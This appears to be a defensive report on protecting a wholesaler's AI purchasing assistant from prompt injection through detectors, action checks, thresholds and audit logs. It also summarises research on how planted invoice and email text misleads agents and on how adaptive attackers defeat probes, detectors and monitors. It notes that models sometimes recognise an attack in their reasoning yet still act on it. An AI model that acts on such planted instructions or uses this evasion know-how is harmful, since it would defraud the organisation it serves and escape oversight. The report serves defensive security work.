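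A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may have little to do with injection. Kale and Vishwanath showed this on six open models in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing agents. They built a baseline from seven simple facts about each conversation, such as the number of messages and the length of the latest tool output. It used neither the text's meaning nor the model's activations, yet it did almost as well as probes on the standard test. Injections in the simulation came at predictable moments and made the tool output longer, so a probe could succeed by tracking position and length.

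To fix this, they added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. One was the same moment in the same task without the injection, and the other was a harmless notice formatted like the attack. This sharply reduced false alarms, and similar examples would probably help anyone who trains a detector on company email. In applications the probes had not been trained on, false alarms stayed low, but the number of attacks the probes caught varied by model.

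Other methods use different internal signals. Attention Tracker measures how much the model attends to the user's instruction while processing the prompt, and its score rises as attention shifts elsewhere. Role probes estimate whether the model represents a passage as a system instruction, a user's message or tool content. If the model's representation of the invoice text resembles that of a system instruction, the model may be treating the text as one.

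These methods differ in whether they track the presence of an injection or its success. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), by two employees of the security company Operant AI, compares five methods on two open models. It uses a ranking measure on which 1 means that every attack scores above every harmless input and 0.5 is no better than chance. On one model, Attention Tracker scored 0.949 for attacks that succeeded and 0.691 for those that failed. PIShield, a probe trained to recognise the presence of an injection, scored 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones. The second model showed the same pattern.

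A detector may therefore be best at catching attacks the assistant would have ignored anyway. One way to address this is to train probes with separate labels for whether an injection is present and whether it breached the model, as *BASIS* (2026) does.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal signals are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible if the attacker can't inspect the model. But Kale and Vishwanath cite work showing that someone who knows about a probe can optimise the input until the activations look harmless. They didn't test their own probes against this attack.

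### Comparing the action with the request

An action check tests whether the user wanted what the agent is about to do. If a buyer asks for a summary of today's email and the agent proposes a payment, the mismatch is evidence of a problem, even if the email looked harmless.

LlamaFirewall's version is AlignmentCheck, which Meta's coverage table lists as the component for attacks without typical attack phrases. According to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*, a language model receives a few worked examples and the agent's whole record so far, including its reasoning, and looks for departures from the user's stated objective. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) called AlignmentCheck "still experimental", although Meta was already using the framework in production. To run it, a company needs an account key for Together, which hosts AI models, so the record and any supplier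 data in it will go to an outside firm.

Anthropic made the opposite choice about reasoning in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code that replaces most requests for the user's approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the action check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because a misled agent could produce a persuasive justification, and tool outputs because they may contain the injection. Injected text in a tool output therefore can't reach the check directly. AlignmentCheck has more evidence but is more exposed to persuasive text.

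Anthropic acknowledges that without tool outputs, the check can't tell whether the agent found a job's number in a query or made it up if the user never named that job. The wholesaler would have the same problem. If a buyer writes "prepare payment for the overdue packaging invoice", a payment to account 5678 matches the request, but the check can't tell whether the account number came from the supplier record or the planted sentence. A fixed rule that compares the number with the record would settle it.

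To save time, Anthropic's check skips some actions, including searches, file reads and edits to files inside the project folder. The rest go through a fast first stage that answers yes or no in a single token and leans towards blocking. Only flagged actions go to a second stage, which reasons before deciding. The second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% on Anthropic's internal traffic, but it also let dangerous actions through more often. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

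### From a score to allow, hold or block

With two thresholds, a system can pass, hold or block an input. Suppose the wholesaler keeps its threshold of 0.8 for holding an email and adds another at 0.98 for blocking. An email that scores 0.41 goes to the assistant, one that scores 0.93 is held for a person to review, and one that scores 0.99 is blocked. If the detector returns no score, the email is also held. When a document is scored in several pieces, the highest score determines the outcome.

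When the input detector in Claude Code's auto mode flags a tool output as suspicious, the software passes the output to the model with a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for. This lets work continue after a false alarm, but it protects less than holding the output because the warning is more text for the model to interpret.

A score of 0.93 does not mean a 93% chance of an attack. The wholesaler receives about 12,000 harmless emails a month, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 120 of them. If it also caught the month's only malicious email, fewer than 1% of the flagged emails would be malicious. Staff who find harmless messages day after day will stop reading flagged emails carefully.

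A sensible way to set the threshold is to score a large sample of the company's own past email and choose the value that only 1% of the messages exceed. This requires no examples of attacks, although an undetected attack in the sample would shift the threshold slightly. A threshold set on data from elsewhere may miss many attacks. In Kale and Vishwanath's tests, a simple text classifier caught 87% of successful attacks in unfamiliar applications when they set its threshold on those applications' normal traffic, but 38% when they kept the threshold from the applications it was trained on.

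Default thresholds can also add a lot of processing time. Many systems use a fast detector first and send only what it flags to a slower judge. At the default threshold of 0.5, the usual kind of probe sent a median of 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the judge, which would take about 88 hours at one second each. The probe trained on the improved data sent 74,000, which would take about 21 hours.

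### Two requests to change bank details

Suppose the packaging supplier really has changed banks. Its accounts clerk writes, "Please update our bank details before you pay this invoice", and attaches the new account number. A week later, a fraudster sends the same sentence from another supplier's hacked mailbox, but attaches their own account number.

A pattern rule that looks for "ignore previous instructions" matches neither email. Prompt Guard should give both low scores, because neither tries to override an instruction. Lowering its threshold far enough to flag the fraud would also flag the genuine request. The two texts differ only in an account number, and the digits don't show who owns the account. A detector that works from the wording alone therefore can't tell which email is fraudulent, however well it is trained.

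Sentences like this are common in business email, and they also cause false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath tested harmless instructions meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 90% of them in familiar applications. Training on the improved data reduced this to 33%, although that data included no sentences of this kind.

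Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection when it contains instructions to do something other than what the agent's user requested. If the buyer asked for a summary, both emails contain an extra task, and an action check should stop either one from changing the supplier record. If the buyer asked the assistant to process suppliers' change requests, both emails are on topic and the check has no basis for blocking the change.

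The sender's address doesn't separate the genuine request from the fraud either, because the fraudster is using the supplier's real mailbox. The difference is whether the supplier opened that account, which can't be determined from the email. An employee can find out by phoning the number already on file, not the one in the email. A detector is most useful here if it recognises that an email concerns bank details and sends it, whether genuine or fraudulent, to someone who will make the call.

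### The argument that screening cannot be complete

David C's comparison with SQL injection gives a general reason to expect detectors to miss some injected instructions. Databases can use parameterised queries to keep commands separate from input, but language models have no equivalent.

Gupta and Tembey describe the same problem in terms of the model's design, in which trusted instructions and a stranger's email become one sequence of tokens processed by the same layers. A label such as "this is untrusted data" is just more tokens in that sequence. David C accepts that marking data this way makes attacks harder, but regards marking, training and detection all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on technology that has none.

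David C proposes thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to manage the risk that will remain after every safeguard is in place.

This argument concerns the assistant and doesn't by itself show that a detector must fail. In theory, a separate program could recognise every text that would mislead a particular model, even if the model itself couldn't. In practice, attackers can rephrase without limit while detectors learn from a finite set of examples, so misses are very likely, though not strictly proven. When two texts are identical, as the two bank emails are, no detector that has only the text can tell them apart.

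### How far better training narrows the gap

The main reply is that a boundary between instructions and data can be useful without being built into the architecture. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from tools is not treated as instructions. If a model follows this hierarchy reliably, the lack of an architectural boundary matters much less in practice.

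There is good evidence that models differ greatly in how well they resist injected instructions. The six open models in Kale and Vishwanath's study carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs with one common form of attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a rate of 3.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards, and zero with auto mode's input detector and action check switched on. The tests were different, so the figures can't be compared precisely. Even so, a company that can choose its model should count resistance to injection in a model's favor.

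General ability is a poor guide to that choice. Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper range, did better than Opus 5 in the same comparison, at 0.93%. A model that recognises an attack may also fail to defend against it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that examined 634 steps where an injection was present and a probe had flagged it. In 47% of them, the model identified the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action.

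Training makes successful attacks rarer, whereas a parameterised query prevents SQL injection whatever the input. This matters because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance that at least one works. Finding no successful attacks in testing is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks the testers tried.

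Better models therefore make David C's argument matter less in practice, without refuting it. He recommends distrusting any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. The wholesaler can apply that test to each task. It can tolerate an occasional bad email summary, but one wrong change to a supplier's bank details could cost it the whole payment, so an employee should make that change after phoning the supplier.

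## Logging what the system saw, decided and did

When a detector wrongly passes an invoice, it raises no error or alert. The wholesaler may find out only weeks later, when the real supplier calls to ask why it hasn't been paid. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents can take different actions even when the prompts appear identical, so running the task again may not show what happened. The wholesaler therefore needs an audit log, a protected record of inputs, decisions and actions that lets an outsider reconstruct the event.

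### A payment that the pipeline held

Suppose a buyer asks the assistant to pay an overdue packaging invoice, and an attacker has planted a sentence in the PDF that gives a new bank account. The detector misses the sentence. A fixed rule should then compare the account with the supplier's record, but the supplier database times out, so the pipeline holds the payment for the purchasing manager to review.

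The software writes an entry at each step. Joined under one task number, the entries make this record, with the hashes shortened:

```
{
  "task":        "T-7731",
  "user":        "staff 0231, buyer",
  "request":     "Prepare payment for the overdue packaging invoice",
  "agent":       "purchasing-assistant-02",
  "permissions": ["read orders", "draft replies", "propose payments"],
  "content": {
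    "received":  "2026-12-03T08:55:10Z",
    "source":    "PDF, email from accounts@packaging-supplier.example",
    "file_hash": "7c1e...",
    "text_hash": "e09b..."
  },
  "screening": {
    "time":      "2026-12-03T09:13:05Z",
    "detector":  "injection-detector 2.3",
    "text_hash": "e09b...",
    "score":     0.41,
    "threshold": 0.80,
    "verdict":   "pass",
    "failure":   null
  },
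  "model": {
    "version":   "assistant-model 2026-11-04",
    "read":      ["e09b...", "51d2..."]
  },
  "tool_call": {
    "time":      "2026-12-03T09:13:20Z",
    "tool":      "propose_payment",
    "arguments": {"supplier": "S-204", "amount": "GBP 4000",
                  "account": "ends 5678"}
  },
  "gate": {
    "time":      "2026-12-03T09:13:30Z",
    "policy":    "payments, version 14",
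    "check":     "account is in the supplier's record",
    "verdict":   null,
    "failure":   "supplier database timed out after 10 seconds",
    "decision":  "hold"
  },
  "approval": {
    "time":      "2026-12-03T09:51:44Z",
    "person":    "staff 0107, purchasing manager",
    "decision":  "reject",
    "reason":    "Phoned number on file; supplier has not changed bank"
  },
  "result":      "not executed",
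  "last_entry":  {"previous_hash": "b84f...", "hash": "2a6d..."}
}
```

In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (2026), Goli, an engineer at the bank Capital One, says such a record should show who the agent is, what it may do at that moment, why a specific action was allowed, what the agent took in beforehand, and whether the organisation can stop it and reconstruct the event. The table breaks these down further.

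| Question | Fields | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and which agent acted? | user, request, agent | A buyer, through the purchasing assistant |
| What could the agent do at the time? | permissions | Propose payments, but not make them |
| What had it read? | content, model.read | The invoice, and the order record (51d2) |
| Which versions were running? | detector, model.version, policy | Injection detector 2.3, the November model and version 14 of the payment policy |
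| Did the screening work? | score, threshold, verdict, failure | It ran normally and missed the attack |
| What did the agent try to do? | tool_call | Propose £4,000 to an account ending 5678 |
| Why did the payment not go ahead? | gate | The account check gave no answer, so the gate held the payment |
| Which person decided, and why? | approval | The purchasing manager, after a phone call |
| What changed as a result? | result | Nothing |
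| In what order did things happen? | received, every time field | Screening came before the proposal |
| Has anyone altered the entries? | last_entry | An auditor can recompute the hashes |

The two "failure" fields distinguish a wrong pass from a missing answer. The detector's field is empty because it returned a verdict, though the wrong one. The gate's field records why it gave no answer, so staff know to repair the database connection rather than change the threshold. Logging the score also lets the wholesaler check, before lowering the threshold to 0.4, how many of last month's emails the new setting would have held.

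The text hash appears three times so an investigator can confirm that the detector and the model received the same text. If the hashes differed, the model might have read hidden words that the detector never checked. The wholesaler must also keep the invoice in quarantine, because a document can't be recovered from its hash.

Ordinary security logs cover only part of what an AI system saw, decided and did. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum, sets the minimum for US federal agencies. Their logs must show who performed an operation, which items they accessed, changed or destroyed, and any changes in privileges. The list does not include model versions or detector scores, so a company that buys a standard logging product will probably have to add those fields itself.

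The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping human-readable logs of which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and what results came back. It also warns that tools may operate outside the agent's monitoring. For example, an assistant's log might show only that it sent a request to a payment system, while the payment system's own log shows what happened next. Recording the task number in both logs lets an investigator match the entries.

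### Clocks, hash chains and deletion

The detector, the gate and the payment system may run on different computers with different clocks. In the sample record, the assistant proposes the payment 15 seconds after the screening. If the detector's clock ran 20 seconds fast, the proposal would appear to come first, and an investigator might waste days looking for how the assistant bypassed the detector. Vought requires agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable time source. Numbering the entries within each task also helps, because the order then doesn't depend entirely on the clocks.

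The log should be append-only, which means that software can add entries but can't change or remove them. A hash chain makes tampering visible if someone gets around that restriction:

1. The software computes a hash of the first entry and stores it with the entry.
2. For each new entry, it combines the previous hash with the new text and computes a hash of both.
3. An auditor repeats the calculation from the beginning. If anyone has changed an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and the mismatch carries through to every later one.

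Someone who controls the entire log can rewrite an entry and recompute all the hashes after it. They can also delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The wholesaler can guard against both by sending the latest hash every few minutes to a separate system with a different administrator. A hash chain can't reveal events that the software never recorded or entries that were false when written.

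Vought's memorandum grades agencies' logging on a scale from 0 to 4. At level 1, it is enough that "logs are stored". Regular hashing first appears at level 3, which agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's August 2026 release of a logging architecture. The memorandum doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other particular method.

The agent should have no credentials for the log. Only the gate, the parser and the other ordinary software around the model should write entries. The October 2026 practices from NIST and its partner agencies assume that capable agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so a permission setting that nobody has tried to break is weak protection.

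Deletion needs human review, but approving the removal of thousands of expired entries one by one is impractical. A manager can instead approve a written schedule that software applies automatically, with a person reviewing any request outside it, including any request from the agent to "clean up" the logs. Level 4, the highest on Vought's scale, calls for "two-gate approvals" of retired logs, presumably two separate sign-offs. None of the memorandum's deadlines requires agencies to reach that level.

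Guidance is less settled on where to store logs. Joint guidance from the United States and several allies in August 2024 recommends central collection, according to a summary Haq helped write for the law firm Alston & Bird. CISA's newer architecture is more cautious. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* that CISA considers a well-governed distributed store better than a central one that strips out context, adds long delays or becomes a fragile chokepoint.

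### What to do when the log is down

The May 2026 guidance recommends comprehensive logs but does not cover what an agent should do when it can't write to them. One fail-closed approach is to refuse any high-impact action that the software can't log. In the decision function earlier in the report, the gate returns "allow" only after it receives confirmation that the action and the verdict have been logged.

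The best argument for this rule is that an attacker who can disable the log could otherwise act without leaving evidence. An unrecorded payment is also harder to correct, because a bank statement may show that £4,000 left the account but not which invoice prompted the payment or which other tasks used that invoice. CISA's architecture, as Zorz quotes it, treats logging as a "security-critical capability" whose compromise can prevent detection and corrupt evidence.

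The drawback is that the pipeline then depends on another service. If the log is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently, the availability of the pipeline in the earlier example falls from 99.4% to 99.3%, and its monthly downtime rises from 4.3 hours to about 5. An attacker could also try to fill the log's storage by flooding the inbox with email. Both problems are smaller if only high-impact actions depend on the main log.

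| Action | While the main log is unavailable |
|---|---|
| Look up an order or draft a reply | Continues, with entries in a small local buffer |
| Send an email or query an outside service | Stops |
| Propose or make a payment | Stops |
| Change or delete a record | Stops |
| Alert staff that the log is down | Continues, by a route that doesn't use the log |

The buffer sits on the gate's own computer and forwards its entries when the main log is available again. It offers less protection because anyone who controls that computer can alter the entries before they are sent. It also needs a size limit, and when it is full, the lookups stop too.

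The log may accept the entry that authorises a payment and then fail before the software can record the result. When the log recovers, it shows an approval with no outcome. The software should then use the task number to check the payment's status in the payment system, and refer the matter to a person if the status is unclear. It must not assume that the payment failed and send it again.

### Evidence and monitors in the October 2026 practices

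Logging can also degrade without triggering an error. Zorz notes that a log source can be fully connected and still be useless in an incident if its entries arrive late, lack key details or contain only summaries. CISA's architecture includes a checklist for testing whether a logging plan works in practice, and one of its questions is whether staff can detect that logging has degraded.

The October 2026 practices ask organisations to secure their monitors and to collect, retain and analyse evidence. NIST and its partners list evidence under incident response, but investigators can collect only what the organisation decided to log before the incident. The text in a model's context, for example, is usually gone once a task ends unless other software has stored it.

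The document also covers near-misses, events that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one, and asks organisations to set criteria and severity scores for them in advance. Prompt injection falls outside this definition too, but the idea is still useful to the wholesaler. The wholesaler lost no money on the held payment, but it should keep the record as carefully as it would for a loss, because that record shows that the detector gave a malicious invoice a score of 0.41.

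The agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that they also caution against using only AI to monitor AI. But Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models in testing, because there was so much data.

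The wholesaler handles smaller volumes and can test its monitor with little effort. Each morning, software sends a harmless test email that the detector must flag. If no alert reaches the purchasing manager within five minutes, the detector, the log or the alert system has failed. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system logs. A simple version would match every payment at the bank with an entry in the log.

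More detailed official advice is still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future work.

### The model's explanation of its own action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can help an investigator, but it is another output of the model and may leave out whatever influenced the action.

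In the invoice case, the reasoning might read "the invoice is overdue, so I will propose payment to the supplier's current account". That sounds sensible but omits the important fact of where the account number came from. An investigator can find the source without the explanation by searching the text the model read, because the number ending 5678 appears only in the PDF.

A reviewer who reads only a model's written reasoning may also wrongly conclude that the model dealt with an attack. In the study of Qwen3-8B described earlier, the model often identified the risk in its reasoning and then took no defensive action. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends alerts when an agent's observed behaviour differs from its stated intentions, which requires storing the two separately.

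Goli similarly argues that a policy layer, not the model's reasoning, should make and record the authorisation decision. In the sample record, the "gate" entry comes from ordinary software, so a persuasive explanation from the model can't change it.

Goli also wants the record to show whether an input influenced a decision, but a log can only show that the planted sentence was in the model's context when it proposed the payment. To test whether the sentence caused the proposal, investigators would have to run the task many times with and without it in an isolated copy of the system. If the assistant chose the new account in 18 of 20 runs with the sentence and in none without it, the cause would be fairly clear. A single run of each would prove little, because an agent can act differently each time.

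### Personal data, passwords and redaction

A full log of the purchasing assistant would contain supplier bank details, employees' messages and negotiated prices, and might also contain passwords or access keys pasted into emails. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that gathering such information in one place makes agent systems attractive targets. A log that copies everything the agent reads is just as attractive a target.

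*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) gives some evidence that stored prompts leak. The security company Dragos seeded two million AI prompts with canary tokens, markers that alert their owner when somebody uses them. It found three breaches at AI providers, and also found providers that ignored settings meant to stop them from keeping prompts. Dragos sells security products, and its finding doesn't show how often an ordinary company's prompts leak, but the finding is a good reason not to treat a provider's "zero retention" setting as proof that no copy exists.

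The usual remedy is redaction, in which software replaces sensitive text with a placeholder before writing the entry. Access keys have recognisable formats and no value as evidence, so the software should always remove them. Personal details are harder to recognise. The *PolicyGuard* system missed about 3.5% of sensitive prompts, and at that rate the missed prompts would enter the log unredacted.

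Redaction also conflicts with preserving evidence. Zorz reports that CISA warns against keeping only a processed version of an event record, because processing can lose details that investigators later need. If the wholesaler redacted every account number, its log couldn't show where the money would have gone.

Keeping two stores largely resolves this. The everyday log contains redacted entries such as "ends 5678", while the original text goes into a separate encrypted store that investigators can open only for a named case. Vought's scale includes encryption at level 2 and above, and "just in time" access at level 4. The everyday log also holds a hash of each original, so an investigator can confirm that an original matches its log entry. The wholesaler can later delete an original containing personal data without breaking the hash chain.

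A plain hash is poor protection for short items. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and look for a match. Software should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and store that key separately from the log.

### Planted text in the log

The log also preserves the attacker's words. If the wholesaler later asks an AI tool to summarise the week's security events, the tool will read the sentence about the new bank account and may follow it. An attacker could also write text for that tool, such as an instruction to classify the event as harmless. This is indirect prompt injection through the log, and it may work weeks after the email arrived.

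For routine sorting, the tool can use fields that ordinary software produced, such as the time, score, verdict and hash. Tool arguments need more care because the model wrote them after reading the invoice. A supplier number that matches a fixed pattern is safe to pass on, but a free-text payment reference could contain the planted sentence. When the tool needs the full text, it should have read-only access to that case and be unable to send messages or delete entries.

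CISA's architecture treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. According to Zorz, CISA asks agencies to keep each original record linked to what the AI produced from it, so that people can review and challenge the result. People still review actions with serious operational, legal or privacy consequences. For instance, if the AI tool marks the held payment as a false alarm, the original entry stays unchanged and the manager can see that the supplier denied changing banks.

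### Volume, sampling and retention

Agents' long reasoning chains and large contexts produce very large logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that repetitive, loosely structured content makes useful signals in these logs harder to find.

US agencies have already tried keeping almost all their log data. Vought's memorandum withdrew a 2021 rule partly because storing vast quantities of data "without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) quotes the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which reported that agencies said a lack of staff, technical problems with logging and limits on sharing threat information had held back their preparation for incidents.

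Some of the repetition is easy to remove. An agent's software typically sends the model the whole context at every step. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. Logging the full context every time stores 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20), or 420,000 tokens. Storing each new piece once and referring to it by its hash takes 40,000, with no loss of information. At roughly four bytes per token and 400 such tasks a day, the yearly total falls from about 245 GB to 23 GB. Either would fit on an inexpensive drive, so the wholesaler is limited by the time staff have to read the log, not by storage.

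Sampling, which means keeping only a fraction of the entries, saves more space but can discard evidence of the attacks a detector missed, which are all among the items it passed. If the wholesaler kept 1% of passed emails and the detector missed one malicious email, there would be a 99% chance that no record of that email survived. The wholesaler should keep a short entry for every item, including its source, hash, score and versions, and use sampling only to decide which full texts a person reads.

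The system should log every hold, refusal and tool failure, not just a sample. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prioritising high-risk incidents, including those where a guardrail was triggered or a reviewer denied an action. Goli would also vary the detail by agent, recording less for one that summarises public documents than for one that can move money or send messages outside the company.

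Vought's memorandum requires agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable, if necessary from an archive, for a year. This is not entirely consistent with level 3 of the memorandum's own scale, which requires only three months of searchable logs. Private companies can use these periods as a starting point, unless the law requires them to keep records for longer.

A shorter retention period would save little, and logs could be deleted before anyone knows they are needed. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the affected agency, was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later. If it had kept logs for only 30 days, the June entries would have been gone by then.

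| Data | Suggested treatment at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Times, identities, hashes, versions, scores and verdicts | Searchable for six months, then archived until a year has passed |
| Original emails, prompts and tool results | Encrypted and restricted for six months |
| Everything connected with a suspected incident | Copied to storage that nobody can alter, and exempt from scheduled deletion until the case closes |
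| Passwords and access keys | Removed before storage |

Deleting the original texts after six months limits the harm from a breach of the log, but if an attack were discovered in the eighth month, only the short entries would remain. The wholesaler could still identify the invoice by its hash and trace every task that used it, but to read the email it would have to ask the supplier for another copy.

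## What controlled tests of detectors found

The detector in the sample log gave a malicious invoice a score of 0.41 and let it through. Researchers measure how often detectors make such mistakes by testing them on texts with known labels. The results depend heavily on where the attacks come from, and especially on whether the attacker can revise an attack after it fails.

### Fixed sets of attacks

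A fixed set is a collection of old attacks and harmless texts given to every detector in the same form. In *InjecGuard* (October 2024), Li and Liu used several fixed sets to compare existing detectors with their own, also called InjecGuard. They took attacks from two public collections, PINT and BIPIA, and ordinary harmless text from PINT and a third collection, WildGuard. They also built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing words common in attacks.

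| Detector, October 2024 | Attacks caught | Ordinary text wrongly flagged | NotInject texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Prompt Guard, first version | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

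Prompt Guard caught the most attacks, but it flagged so much ordinary text that its detection rate means little. The broad "injection" label that Meta later dropped may have caused many of these false alarms. Llama Guard 3 mainly detects harmful content, which may explain why it missed most injections. The figures are two years old and don't show which product to buy today.

Li and Liu rank the detectors by average accuracy across the three kinds of text, but this average can mislead. A program that never flagged anything would get every harmless text right and every attack wrong, and its average of 66.7% would be higher than the 63.8% of ProtectAI's detector. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, argues in work with the chip maker NVIDIA that a good test measures missed attacks, false positives, delay and cost together. InjecGuard and GPT-4o score almost equally in the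 table, but InjecGuard took 15 milliseconds per text and GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds.

### Harmless text that detectors block

To build NotInject, Li and Liu looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text. A language model and three people with security expertise removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences that each used one, two or three of the remaining 113 words, and people checked the results.

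All four existing open-source detectors wrongly flagged more than 40% of these sentences. In one example, ProtectAI's detector treated a programmer's question about ignoring a warning as an attack, because it gave most of its attention to the word "ignore".

Training a detector on more attacks can raise its false positive rate. When Li and Liu added 435 examples in formats such as email and spreadsheets, the share of attacks their detector caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but its false positive rate on NotInject also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%. They then fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. After they added 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch, the false positive rate fell to 12.7% and the detection rate rose slightly.

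The test probably overstates how well InjecGuard works, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training sentences and NotInject to the same pattern. Even so, InjecGuard flagged 14.3% of ordinary text. At that rate, the wholesaler would hold 57 of its 400 harmless emails a day and spend nearly two hours reviewing them.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* examined overblocking in commercial products. In tests completed before 10 March 2025, the researchers compared the guardrails of three unnamed cloud platforms. They used the same underlying model on each platform, set every safety filter to its strictest level, and submitted 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked in an earlier study.

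| Platform, early 2025 | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter | Jailbreaks blocked by the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (52.8%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91.1%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (92.7%) |

Platform 3 wrongly blocked 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 13.1%. The study's tables give the same figure, though one line of its text gives 14.0%. Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code, so a company with a different mix of requests would get a different rate.

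The output filters caught no more than two harmful responses on any platform, partly because the model itself refused many of the requests. Unit 42 tested only prompts that a user might type, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how well the filters would catch instructions hidden in a supplier's email.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports such tests on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used automated attackers that revised their attempts in response to feedback, and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. They gave the automated attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence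 would hold, not how much computing power it would take to break it.

Four of the 12 defences were detectors. The automated attacker saw each detector's score and decision after every try. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Prompt Guard, ProtectAI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, a later version of InjecGuard. The human participants also produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors.

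The other defences did no better. Two defences that rearrange or mark the text in the prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with standard attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because automated graders can also be fooled.

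A stranger who emails the wholesaler never sees the detector's score, which makes an attack harder, but perhaps not by enough. Against MELON, a defence that runs the agent twice and compares its actions, the automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. The human participants had only limited feedback, yet in one subset of scenarios they collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%.

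The collective result counts a scenario as broken if anyone in the competition broke it. The purchasing inbox may never attract that many skilled attackers, although a single attacker could copy wording that worked elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

### Why a high score on old attacks predicts so little

A detection rate on a fixed set is an average over the attacks that the testers collected. If a detector catches 990 of 1,000 old attacks, its 99% detection rate applies only to attackers who pick from those attacks at random. An attacker who finds one of the ten that pass can send it every time, and the detector will never catch it.

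Developers also train detectors on the same kinds of attack that appear in public test sets, so a high score may mostly reflect that overlap. Many of the attacks that succeeded in Nasr and colleagues' study contained nothing obviously malicious. A vendor can therefore raise its score on a fixed test set by catching more of the obvious attacks, without getting better at catching the less obvious ones.

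Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, shows how much test results depend on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models on 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each. It then repeated the test on the same scenarios, replacing only the attacker with one it had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 with its injection detectors switched on, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 0.39% to 18.21%. With the detectors off, it rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

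### Scoring the whole agent

A detector's miss does harm only if the agent then acts on the planted text. AgentDojo, the simulated workplace for testing agents, measures this directly. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, divided among office work, banking, Slack messages and travel. Pairing each task with each attacker goal in the same group gives

40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949 cases

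The benchmark scores whether the agent completes the user's task and, separately, whether it achieves the attacker's goal. If the wholesaler's assistant prepared the right payment but also sent the price list to a stranger, it would pass the first measure and fail the second. An assistant that refused to open the email would avoid the attack but leave the user's task undone.

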